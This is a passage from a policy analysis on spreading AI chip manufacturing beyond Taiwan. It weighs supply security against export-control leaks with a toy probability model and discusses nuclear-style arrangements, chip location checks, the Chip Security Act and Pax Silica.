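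Taiwan's government guards manufacturing know-how more actively. A 2025 amendment to its industrial law lets it block an investment abroad, or attach conditions to it, if the investment could harm national security. Officials also require the processes TSMC uses abroad to lag behind those in Taiwan. They used to ask for a gap of one generation, and in late 2025 they began to describe a gap of two.

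It isn't clear how strictly officials will apply the two-generation rule. The first Arizona fab met the older standard because it opened with 4 nm when TSMC was already making 3 nm chips in Taiwan. TSMC expects to start A14 production in Taiwan in 2028 and says it will eventually use A14 in Phoenix. If Taiwan had to be two full nodes ahead before Phoenix could make A14, and TSMC kept introducing a node every two to three years, Phoenix would have to wait until about 2032 to 2034. The wait would be shorter if officials counted intermediate versions as generations. TSMC has its own reasons to start each node near its research teams, so the government's rule and the company's preference have not yet openly conflicted.

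The rule exists to keep Taiwan indispensable and has little to do with preventing the misuse of AI chips. It still affects control, because it keeps production of the newest AI chips in one place several years longer than American policy would.

American officials have pushed to move more chip production from Taiwan to the United States. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick proposed that the two each supply half of the chips that America uses, and Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government would not agree. Under a trade deal in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees of the same size. Lutnick then said that the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and threatened high tariffs on companies that stayed away. In February Cheng called the 40% goal impossible,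 because an industry built over decades could not simply move.

Taiwan has thus accepted the investment but refused to agree to a share. Lutnick's 40% covers the whole supply chain and Kung Ming-hsin's forecast of 20% by 2036 covers only the most advanced capacity, but no reasonable conversion would make them agree. Pressure on Taiwan continues. In September 2026, Lutnick said that a planned tariff on chips would exempt companies that commit to making them in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Taiwan depends on American weapons and the American market, so it has limited room to refuse. It can slow the move, mostly by pointing out that the United States doesn't have the engineers, suppliers and land ready.

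### Inspecting a place that most states do not recognise

A treaty to track AI chips would need inspectors in Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants, but Taiwan can't join most treaties. Only about a dozen states recognise it, and Beijing, which claims the island, has held China's seat at the United Nations since 1971.

Nuclear inspections offer a way round this. Taiwan had already ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recognised Beijing in December 1971. The same month, an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency came into force, allowing IAEA inspectors to go on visiting Taiwan's nuclear sites, as they still do. The agency deals with Taiwan without treating it as a state, and Beijing has tolerated this for more than fifty years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*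 proposes copying this arrangement for AI.

The nuclear case is a better precedent for inspectors' access to Taiwan than for Taiwan's compliance. Taiwan worked secretly towards a nuclear weapon in the 1970s and 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting it. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States, the American government ended the programme by making Taiwan shut down a research reactor. The agreement worked in the end because the United States, a powerful third party, could compel Taiwan to comply.

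A chip treaty would make that role harder to fill. The United States and China would lead the council overseeing the draft agreement, and each could check compliance by its own means. China might not trust Washington to vouch for TSMC, which supplies American companies, and any arrangement that let Chinese officials into Taiwan's most valuable factories would alarm Taipei. The IAEA lets states reject individual inspectors, and Taiwan would surely demand the same right. Taiwan also needs a formal status that Beijing can accept. It has belonged to the World Trade Organization since 2002 as a separate customs territory, which shows that the two sides can agree on a status when both want the result.

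Concentrating chip manufacturing reduces the number of sites that inspectors must visit, but it has put most of them in Taiwan, the one major producer that cannot simply join the treaty. Fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto avoid this problem because the American and Japanese governments can sign for them.

### Whether one state has too much power

The November 2026 rule shows why other governments might object to these controls. It requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach forbidden buyers, according to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor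 can. The exemption may have a security reason, since BIS can investigate American companies more easily, but it also favours American business. The Commerce Department has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

Taiwan has also tried to use chip exports as leverage in a dispute unrelated to security or AI. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which wanted Taiwan to move its unofficial embassy out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later, when South Africa offered talks.

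Defenders of compute controls can reply that somebody has to be able to refuse dangerous buyers, and that a power which can't be abused probably couldn't stop anyone either. That is true, but it doesn't settle who should hold the power or under what rules. Export controls get unusually little supervision. US law exempts them from most of the court review that applies to other regulations, and foreign governments have no vote in Congress. The most effective check on the H200 sales came from Beijing, which could keep the chips out, but a country that wants chips and can't get them doesn't have that option.

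Spreading fabs would do little to limit American power, because the foreign direct product rule would cover AI chips from nearly all the planned plants. Only a foundry beyond the reach of American rules would reduce that power. Such a foundry could help a country that Washington had treated unfairly, but it could equally supply a buyer that most governments would want to stop.

The draft treaty would share the power by putting chip controls under an international council. At first only the United States and China would be members, and others would join as the council expanded. Neither government could then ration chips on a whim, but Malaysia and Brazil would still live under rules that others had made. The proposal acknowledges that it creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but considers the present course riskier.

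## The trade-off worked through with numbers

TSMC has had one large known leak to Huawei and no long halt in production, which is too little evidence to show how many countries should make AI chips. The small model below illustrates what the answer depends on. Its probabilities are invented round numbers.

### One country or five

Suppose country i makes a share sᵢ of the world's AI chips. In any year its production stops with probability qᵢ, and its controls leak with probability lᵢ. What happens in one country has no effect on the others. If production stops, the country loses its output for the whole year, and no other country makes up the difference.

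Each country then adds either its whole share to the world's loss or nothing. On average it adds its share times its chance of stopping, so the total is:

expected loss = Σ sᵢqᵢ

If every country has the same risk q, the expected loss is simply q, however many countries there are. The number of countries changes the variance, which measures how far the loss swings around its average. Country i adds sᵢ²q(1 − q) to it, and the variances of independent events add up:

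variance = q(1 − q) Σ sᵢ²

The sum of squared shares is 1 when one country makes everything and 0.2 when five countries each make a fifth, so moving from one to five cuts the variance by 80%. The table uses a 5% yearly risk for every country.

| | One country | Five equal countries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of output | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of losing everything | 5% | About 3 in 10 million |
| Chance of losing 40% or more | 5% | 2.3% |
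| Chance of at least one stoppage | 5% | 22.6% |

The chance that all five stop in the same year is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3.2 million, and the chance that at least one stops is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Spreading production trades a rare disaster for smaller, more frequent losses. *The optimal number of suppliers considering the costs of individual supplier failures* (2007) criticises earlier sourcing models for counting only the case in which every supplier fails.

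Leaks follow the same arithmetic, with l in place of q. On average 5% of output comes from a leaking country in both cases, but the chance that at least one country leaks rises from 5% to 22.6%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) applies this formula to groups in which any member can take a harmful step alone. All the members mean well, and the harm comes from whoever most overestimates the step's value. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step is good, four members have about a 50% chance that one of them takes it. A country can therefore leak even if its government is not hostile. Japan and Norway licensed the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales because they believed the false paperwork.

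### How harm grows with the share lost

The expected loss of production is the same for one country and five, so the choice between them depends on whether losing a fifth of production causes more or less than a fifth of the harm of losing all of it. The next table shows the average yearly harm as a percentage of the harm from losing everything, again assuming a 5% risk in each country.

| How harm grows | One country | Five equal countries |
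|---|---|---|
| With the square of the share lost | 5% | 1.2% |
| In proportion to the share lost | 5% | 5% |
| With the square root of the share lost | 5% | 10.6% |
| Any loss does the full harm | 5% | 22.6% |

Harm from a supply disruption probably grows faster than the share of supply lost. Buyers first use up stocks and cut their least valuable products, then have to cut more important ones as the shortage deepens. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026) models an economy in which firms that lack one critical input cut output, and the cuts spread along the supply chain until the economy collapses. When each input has only a few alternative suppliers, the shock needed to trigger a collapse grows with the square root of their number, so four times as many suppliers would double it. That result assumes that disruptions to suppliers are independent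 and that firms can switch suppliers at once, which chip designers cannot do.

If output fell exactly in proportion to the chips lost, as Bloomberg Economics' main scenarios assume, spreading production among equally risky countries would not reduce average harm. The case for spreading would then depend on new hosts being safer than Taiwan, or on effects that Bloomberg Economics treats separately or leaves out, such as financial panic.

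The harm from leaks depends on what governments fear. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which implies that a secret project needs only a small part of world output. Suppose the world makes 10 million AI chips a year, each producing country has a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, and a country that leaks lets 5% of its output through. One of five equal countries would leak 100,000 chips, and a single country making everything would leak 500,000. Either is enough for one secret project, so five countries are much worse than one because there are five chances of a leak. If governments fear a rival's total computing power instead, the extra 400,000 chips matter a great deal, but a leak is less likely with only one country. The average leak is 25,000 chips a year in both cases, so spreading production makes little difference.

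Let H be the harm from a year without any AI chip production and L the harm from a leak of any size. If the harm from halts grows with the square of the share lost, the average yearly harm is 0.05H + 0.05L with production in one country and 0.012H + 0.226L with production in five. Five countries are better only if H is more than about 4.6 times L. Bloomberg Economics' figures imply that a one-year blockade would cost the world about $5.9 trillion. If H is that large, spreading production is better unless a single leak does more than about $1.3 trillion of damage. Nobody has a credible estimate for L, and the 5% risks are invented, but the comparison shows how much harm a leak would have to do to outweigh the benefit of spreading production.

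### Unequal risks

Taiwan probably has a higher chance of a long halt than Arizona. If the yearly risk is 5% in Taiwan and 1% in Arizona, moving 15% of output to Arizona cuts the expected loss of output from 5% to 4.4%, and moving another 5% of output cuts it to 4.2%. Average harm therefore falls even if harm is proportional to the share lost, unlike in the equal-risk case. But the chance of losing at least 85% of production is still 5% after the first move, because Taiwan still makes that much. If harm grows with the square of the share lost, the first move cuts average harm by about a quarter, compared with three-quarters for an equal split among five countries.

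Leaks also depend on who is trying to get chips. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) assumes that a limited number of groups make a limited number of attempts at theft. He rejects earlier models that gave each nuclear site a fixed chance of theft, so that every new site added to the total risk. He argues that the sites with the weakest security account for most of the risk, because thieves are more likely to choose them and to succeed there.

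Under Bunn's assumption, if a smuggler makes one attempt a year and has a 5% chance of success in any country, the yearly risk is 5% whether there is one host or five. Adding hosts that are as careful as the first does not weaken control. If one of the five is lax and a smuggler there has a 20% chance, the yearly risk rises to 20%. Buyers of AI chips are better funded than most nuclear thieves and can try several countries at once, as Soviet buyers of machine tools did, so the real risk probably lies between the estimates from Bunn's assumption and the independent model. Under both, the least careful host is the main concern.

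*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that chip-producing states would not tolerate an insecure "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules, and could refuse to export chips to it. That threat is much weaker against a country that makes its own chips, because withholding chipmaking machines or parts takes effect slowly.

### One company or one supplier behind every site

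Five countries are independent sources only if no single event can stop them all. *How many suppliers are best?* (Berger, Gerstenfeld and Zeng, 2004) distinguishes "super-events", which affect many or all suppliers, from "unique events", which affect only one. For TSMC, a super-event might be a cyberattack on systems that all its fabs use, or a serious fault in a new process.

Suppose such an event has a 1% chance each year, in addition to each country's own 5% risk. The chance of total loss is then 5.95% with one country, 1.25% with two and 1.01% with three. Adding more countries barely lowers it, because the 1% event would still halt production in all of them. Two or three well-chosen countries therefore give almost all the protection against a total halt that adding countries can provide. Further protection has to come from a different company.

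More generally, if stoppages in any two countries have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes q(1 − q)[ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ sᵢ²]. Adding more countries cannot reduce it below ρq(1 − q).

Common ownership limits the added risk of leaks. If TSMC's checks on its customers either work at every site or fail at every site, the chance of at least one leak stays at 5% with five countries instead of rising to 22.6%. Spreading TSMC's own fabs protects supply less than the simple model implies, but it also weakens control less. A new company such as Rapidus would protect supply more but add a separate chance of a leak.

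A shared supplier can make spreading production worse than doing nothing. Suppose five countries each make a fifth of the dies but all packaging stays in Taiwan. A die made in any of the other four countries needs both that country and Taiwan to keep working. If each country has a 5% chance of an interruption, that die has a 9.75% chance of never becoming a finished chip, and the expected loss across all chips rises from 5% to 8.8%. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), the BCG study that projected capacity for 2032, defines resilience broadly as improved geographic diversification. By that definition, the move would make wafer production more resilient, even though customers would receive fewer chips on average. An interruption at ASML would do less immediate damage than one in packaging, because fabs could run the machines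 they already have until they needed parts or repairs.

Spare capacity helps more than adding countries. If five countries could each raise output by 25% in an emergency, any four could fully replace the fifth, and the chance of a shortage would fall from 22.6% to 2.3%. *Supplier Network Configuration and Contingency Planning Considering Multiple Demand Points* (Ruiz-Torres, Mahmoodi and Zeng, 2018) found a similar effect in an example based loosely on an appliance maker with three factories and five possible suppliers. The cheapest plan used two suppliers when none could make up for another's failure, and four when they could raise output and ship to any factory.

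Keeping leading-edge fabs idle as a reserve would be extremely expensive. The surviving fabs could partly substitute for them by making AI chips in place of phone chips, provided the designers had already prepared versions for those fabs. Packaging plants for AI chips have no comparable reserve.

Private buyers may not pay for this protection. *Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (2024) models a firm that adds a supplier only if doing so raises its expected profit. As the risk among its suppliers grows, the firm wants more suppliers at first, but beyond a certain level of risk the number it wants falls steeply.

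### Rules that need every government's consent

A chip treaty needs every host to agree to inspections, so each new host adds one more that could refuse. If each host has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the rest, the chance that all agree is 90% with one host, 59% with five and 35% with ten. "The Unilateralist's Curse", by Bostrom and his co-authors, treats this as the reverse of its main problem, in which any one actor can go ahead alone. Its example is a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it.

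*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international agreement under which chip-making governments such as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, along with the EU, would give their manufacturers production quotas. If there were five members and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, there would be a 59% chance that all five would agree.

If the scheme can work without one of the five countries, it has a 92% chance of holding, slightly better than the 90% for a single host. But the country that stays out could expand production to sell the chips the others hold back. New fabs take years to build, so the scheme could survive one refusal for a time. It would fail sooner if Taiwan were the country that refused.

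Licences work the other way round, because one refusal is enough to stop a sale. If Washington and a host government each independently catch 90% of bad sales, only 1% get past both. But governments do not really decide independently. Several hosts that depend on American protection might all agree to the rules under American pressure, or all abandon them if Washington did.

### How many countries production is really spread across

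The sum of squared shares also measures concentration. One divided by that sum is the effective number of countries, meaning the number of equal-sized countries that would produce the same variance. It is 5 for five equal countries but about 1.5 if one country makes 80% and another 20%.

Economists multiply the same sum by 10,000 to get the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American antitrust agencies use to measure market concentration. The agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, roughly the level for five or six equal firms. *Artificial Intelligence* gives advanced packaging an index of 8,100, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and EUV lithography about 10,000. These indexes measure concentration by company, and they imply effective numbers of about 1.2, 2.4 and 1 companies.

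The next table counts countries for logic chips, using the shares and forecasts discussed earlier and two TrendForce forecasts for 2030. In March 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected the United States to have 22% of advanced capacity by 2030. By December it expected 28%, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). The rows for these two forecasts show ranges because the remaining capacity could be divided among other countries in different ways.

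| Source and year | Processes | Taiwan | United States | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, 2019 | Below 10 nm | 92% | 0% | 1.2 |
| Varadarajan and colleagues, 2022 | Below 10 nm | 69% | 0% | 1.7 |
| TrendForce, forecast for 2030 | "Advanced" | 58% | 22% | 2.4–2.6 |
| TrendForce's later forecast for 2030, via SemiMedia | "Advanced" | 55% | 28% | 2.4–2.6 |
| Varadarajan and colleagues, forecast for 2032 | Below 10 nm | 47% | 28% | 3.2 |
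| Kung Ming-hsin, forecast for 2030 | 5 nm and below, these two countries only | 85% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Kung Ming-hsin, forecast for 2036 | 5 nm and below, these two countries only | 80% | 20% | 1.5 |

The table suggests an effective number between 1.5 and 3 in the 2030s, even though five or more countries will have suitable fabs. The 3.2 is probably too high for AI chips. It is based on a forecast that still included Intel's cancelled plant at Magdeburg, and it counts Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China as separate risks, although a war over Taiwan could disrupt shipping from all four. Counting those four as one region lowers the number to 2.1. A higher number for logic also helps little while the number for packaging is about 1.2, because customers need both.

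### What nobody has measured

The shares are the best-known inputs in the model, though even they depend on what counts as advanced. The probabilities are much less certain. TSMC has operated since 1987 without a year-long halt, but 39 years without one is statistically consistent with any constant yearly risk up to about 7%, so the record is too short to distinguish a 0.1% risk from the 5% in the model. It is also a poor guide to the future, since China's military is much stronger than it was for most of that time.

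Leaks are even harder to estimate. The Sophgo case is the only large one known at TSMC since 2020. One event in six years is consistent with a yearly chance between about 0.4% and 60%, and there may be other undiscovered cases. The chance also changes with the rules. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's own chip industry and overly loose ones let evasion continue.

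Nobody has measured how strongly stoppages in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would coincide, or how long it would take to move a large AI chip between foundries in an emergency. The harm from a leak is the least known input, and it affects the answer most. Bunn faced a similar difficulty with nuclear terrorism, where informed estimates of the chance of an attack on a major city within ten years ranged from 1% to 50%. He said the risk could not be calculated reliably, and offered his model as a way to make assumptions explicit and compare policies.

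In *Uncertainty of Supply Chains* (2024), a planner who does not know the odds of disruption and wants to guard against bad ones does best by buying equally from each location. That supports spreading production more evenly than current plans do, but the model covers only interruptions to supply. A planner who is equally unsure about leaks and thinks the first leaked chips do most of the harm would have reason to keep the number of hosts small.

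## Arrangements that aim at both secure supply and control

A new host country weakens control of AI chips mainly if it can run its chip factory without restrictions. Several arrangements would therefore let a country have chips, or even its own factory, if it accepts controls. Governments have the longest experience of such bargains with nuclear fuel, where countries seeking a secure supply alarmed others by building plants that could also make material for bombs.

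### What governments did about nuclear fuel

Most power reactors run on uranium in which 3% to 5% of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Natural uranium contains only 0.7%, and enrichment plants raise the share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same machines can raise it to about 90%, which is suitable for a weapon. A country with its own plant is less vulnerable to a foreign supplier cutting it off, but it is also closer to being able to build a bomb.

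In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments, including Russia and China. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. Since 1992, a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers has had to let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear facilities before members will sell it reactors or fuel. The group offers supply in return for inspection, whereas CoCom refused to sell to the Soviet bloc.

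The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any member can block a change, as National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) points out. A powerful member can also push through an exception. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to allow nuclear sales to India, which had nuclear weapons, had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. The United States could make similar exceptions for friendly countries in a chip agreement.

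Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands chose shared ownership. In 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop uranium-enrichment centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, gave each country a plant on its own soil without a separate national programme. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies own the rest. The three governments must agree before Urenco shares its technology with another country. In 2010 Urenco opened a fourth plant, in New Mexico, using centrifuges supplied as "black boxes", which the staff can run without learning how to build them.

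TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto already resemble the New Mexico plant in that the host gets a factory and the foreign owner keeps most of the know-how. But no treaty gives a group of governments joint authority over TSMC. A fab is also harder to run as a black box. ASML maintains its own EUV machines, but the fab's engineers have to understand the rest of the process to keep yields up.

Urenco's shared ownership did not prevent one of the most damaging leaks of nuclear technology. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan used them to make bomb material, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The owners also disagreed about customers. In 1978 many Dutch politicians opposed a contract to supply Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation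 Treaty.

The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to make new enrichment plants unnecessary. Since 2019 the agency has kept about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. Donors funded the bank with $150 million. A country that cannot buy fuel on the market can buy it from the bank if it complies with IAEA inspections. No country is known to have used the bank, so it is hard to say whether it has discouraged any country from building a plant.

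A promise of supply also has to be believable. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in a French-led enrichment plant that entitled it to 10% of the output. It received none of the uranium after its 1979 revolution, and Iranian officials have cited this as a reason to enrich at home. Taiwan or the United States would face the same doubts if it asked a country to give up its own fab in exchange for guaranteed chips, especially given the changes in American export policy since January 2025.

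A reserve of AI chips would work much less well than a reserve of uranium. Uranium keeps for decades, but AI chips go out of date within a few years. A million chips would cost $31 billion at the 2025 price of an H100 (about $31,000), about 200 times as much as the fuel bank. That reserve would replace only about five weeks of output if the world makes 10 million chips a year, as in the model in the previous section.

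The fuel bank also protects mainly against suppliers that refuse to sell. Four companies, Rosatom of Russia, Urenco, Orano of France and CNNC of China, provide nearly all commercial enrichment. If one stopped, the others could cover part of the loss, but no combination of companies could replace TSMC's production in Taiwan. Protecting the chip supply therefore requires working factories outside Taiwan, which makes Urenco a more useful model than the fuel bank.

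### What the nuclear numbers imply for five host countries

The nuclear controls cover industries with many more producers than chipmaking has. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers.

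By about 2030, probably at most five companies, in five jurisdictions, will make logic dies for AI chips in volume. That is fewer makers than for any good on the nuclear dual-use list, and HBM and EUV machines would have even fewer. If governments can control goods with dozens of makers, the number of chip companies alone is a weak reason to think that a fifth host jurisdiction would make AI chips too hard to control.

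The comparison supports only a modest conclusion, because nuclear controls have sometimes failed too. Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built nuclear weapons since 1974, although South Africa later dismantled its own. Nearly all governments want AI chips, while most don't want nuclear weapons. A chip designer may also sell millions of chips a year through several layers of resellers, whereas a nuclear supplier has few customers to check.

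Which governments join a chip agreement probably matters more than how many chipmakers there are. Russia and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but China rejects the controls on AI chips and already makes its own. Belfield says a chip agreement would need the cooperation of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A leading-edge fab in India would add a government to that list, but Japan's new fabs would not, because Japan is already on it as a supplier of equipment and materials.

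### Subsidies with conditions

Governments already attach conditions when they pay for fabs. Companies that take grants under the US CHIPS Act of 2022 may not expand their advanced production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea by more than 5% for ten years, or their older plants there by more than 10%. A company that breaks these limits can lose its whole award. The US government agreed grants with TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Micron and SK Hynix in 2024, so its conditions applied to almost every company that makes AI logic dies or HBM outside China.

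These conditions restrict where a company builds, while export rules govern its sales. They will also expire around 2034, only a few years after many of the new plants open. The penalty may be too small to matter to TSMC, since its $6.6 billion grant is about 2.5% of its $265 billion Arizona plan. Governments can also waive their conditions. When the US government converted Intel's remaining grants into shares in August 2025, it gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid.

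Japan and the EU have used subsidies to secure supply. Japan expects the companies it supports to keep producing for at least ten years and to raise output during shortages. Plants with special status under the EU's Chips Act must put priority orders first in a declared crisis. TSMC's Dresden project has sought this status. No government is known to have made chip tracking a condition of a grant, although such a condition would fit easily into these contracts. A host government could require a subsidized fab to mark each AI die, vet its customers and admit inspectors.

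The host's bargaining power would depend on how much of the cost it paid. Japan offered about $8 billion towards TSMC's original plans for Kumamoto, which were to cost more than $20 billion. That gives Japan much more leverage per fab than the United States has in Arizona. But a government that demands too much can lose the project to a rival host, and governments that compete for fabs have little reason to insist on inspections. Minimum conditions agreed by all the hosts would reduce that problem.

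### Equipment only for countries likely to accept inspections

Barnett would set the condition one step earlier, when a country buys the machines for a fab. This is less strict than keeping production where it is, because a country likely to accept inspections could still build a fab. It would work best for the newest processes, since every leading-edge fab outside China needs EUV machines from one company.

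Barnett's ratings support asking a country to accept international checks before it receives chipmaking machines. He rates a refusal as reversible, since a later government may change its mind, but considers the loss of control over new chip production difficult to reverse. A country also has more reason to agree to inspections before it has a fab.

No government applies this test in late 2026. The Netherlands refuses to sell EUV machines to China, but that policy targets Chinese military power and technology. No system of AI inspections exists for a buyer to accept either, so officials would have to guess how the buyer would behave in ten or twenty years. Such guesses can fail badly, as when the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and highly enriched fuel in the 1960s, while the Shah was an ally.

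In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules for enrichment equipment in a way that relies less on predicting how a buyer will behave. A buyer must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply with its inspection agreement and accept terms that prevent copying of the equipment. A similar rule for chipmaking equipment could require a government to pass a law on marking AI chips and admit inspectors for a trial visit before ASML ships the first EUV machine. Officials could check both conditions. India would be a natural early case, because its first fab, at Dholera, doesn't need EUV machines but any later fab at 3 nm would.

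The proposal depends most on the Dutch government's cooperation, and a Dutch company would have to turn away customers for the sake of a treaty that doesn't exist. Countries that were denied machines would also have more reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers as those companies improve.

### A common licence or a shared registry

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would be a common licensing rule for AI chips. It borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept inspections. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that followed agreed safety rules and tracked their chips. An international AI agency would help write the rules and check compliance. A country that failed to comply could still qualify later. Belfield expects China to stay outside at first because of its rivalry with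 the United States and American fears of espionage.

He would start with a registry of chips and their owners. He thinks as few as six companies could supply the reports: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list already omits AMD, a large chip designer. Spreading production would add Samsung, Intel and perhaps Rapidus, bringing the total, with AMD, to about ten companies, which is still manageable. The agreement would then add audits of companies handling chips, security features inside the chips, and finally a ban on large sales to countries outside the agreement.

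Belfield acknowledges that such a deal would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that excluded countries might see it as unfair, as some see the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent it. The threat of losing imported chips would also have less effect on a host that makes its own, though for now it would usually still need foreign HBM and packaging.

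No common licence or registry existed in early December 2026, but the technical control lists are becoming more alike. In November 2026 the EU extended its 2025 controls to weaker data-centre chips with high enough performance per square millimetre, according to the National Law Review article. The new limits of 1,600 for performance and 5.92 for density match those in the main American rule. They would cover Nvidia's A100 from 2020 but not the H20, which it designed for China. Each EU country still issues its own licences, so two members can reach different decisions on the same sale.

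The United States has removed two schemes that could have grown into a common licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule abolished an exemption for certain trusted companies and an authorization for approved data centres. Under the second scheme, BIS could vet a foreign data centre once and then let it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. A group of allies could have shared the vetting, but the new rule leaves the decisions with BIS.

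### Location checks built into chips

Governments would depend less on the records of fabs and resellers if they could verify a chip's location. One method measures how long the chip takes to reply to messages from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometres away. China is over 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a smuggler there could delay the chip's reply but could not reduce the round trip below 15 milliseconds.

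The chip signs its answers with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of that key as the main security problem, because a computer in Singapore could then answer in place of a chip in China. Physical inspections don't have this weakness and need no new technology, but governments have to let inspectors in. Signal checks can reveal only a chip's general location, which owners may find easier to accept. Neither method shows who is using a chip remotely.

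The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to be protected against diversion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The committee's bill did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch. Companies could count existing security practices towards the requirement, and the commerce secretary could waive parts of it if they harmed American competitiveness.

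The permitted methods differ greatly in strength. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies could comply through inspections, declarations or location signals. A declaration adds little if the company has been deceived, as the Sophgo case showed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee text calls for "periodic" audits, which could give a dishonest owner time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman is a blogger with no legal experience, but the objection is sound, since surprise visits are important in nuclear inspection. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and exporters could ship millions more chips without it in that time.

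The Semiconductor Industry Association told lawmakers in March that tracking might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do it. Nvidia did not comment, but its later actions support his account. Eastland reports that around the end of November Nvidia said it would require cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chip locations for US government audits.

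By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. If the act becomes law, the requirement should take effect by the end of 2027, before the planned 3 nm fab in Kumamoto opens. The committee text covers chips moving between or within foreign countries as well as exports from the United States, so the requirement could apply to any chip covered by US law, wherever it is made.

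Location checks are one of the few arrangements that spreading fabs barely affects, because they depend on the chip's designer and most designers of AI chips are American. Their main limits are the roughly 20 million chips already in use, Huawei's chips, and buyers who refuse chips that report to American servers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off features in the H20. Nvidia denied installing them.

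### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the only one of these arrangements that already has many members. The United States launched it on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined soon after, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). It had grown to 24 members by June 2026, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The members include the Netherlands, Germany and India.

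Pax Silica's founding declaration never mentions export controls. Its closest passage, in the version published in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, recognises the importance of "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies from "countries or entities of concern". Each government would still choose its own policies. Asia Times quotes a claim that the group commits its members to a process for aligning their export controls, but the declaration contains no such commitment.

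A later copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website is weaker still. It replaces "coordinating the enforcement" with "cooperation on the enforcement" and drops the reference to countries of concern. In both versions the members seek to build trusted networks, but the later one omits the word "only" and the condition that the networks be free from those countries' control. The group has gained members, and these changes probably made the text easier for them to sign.

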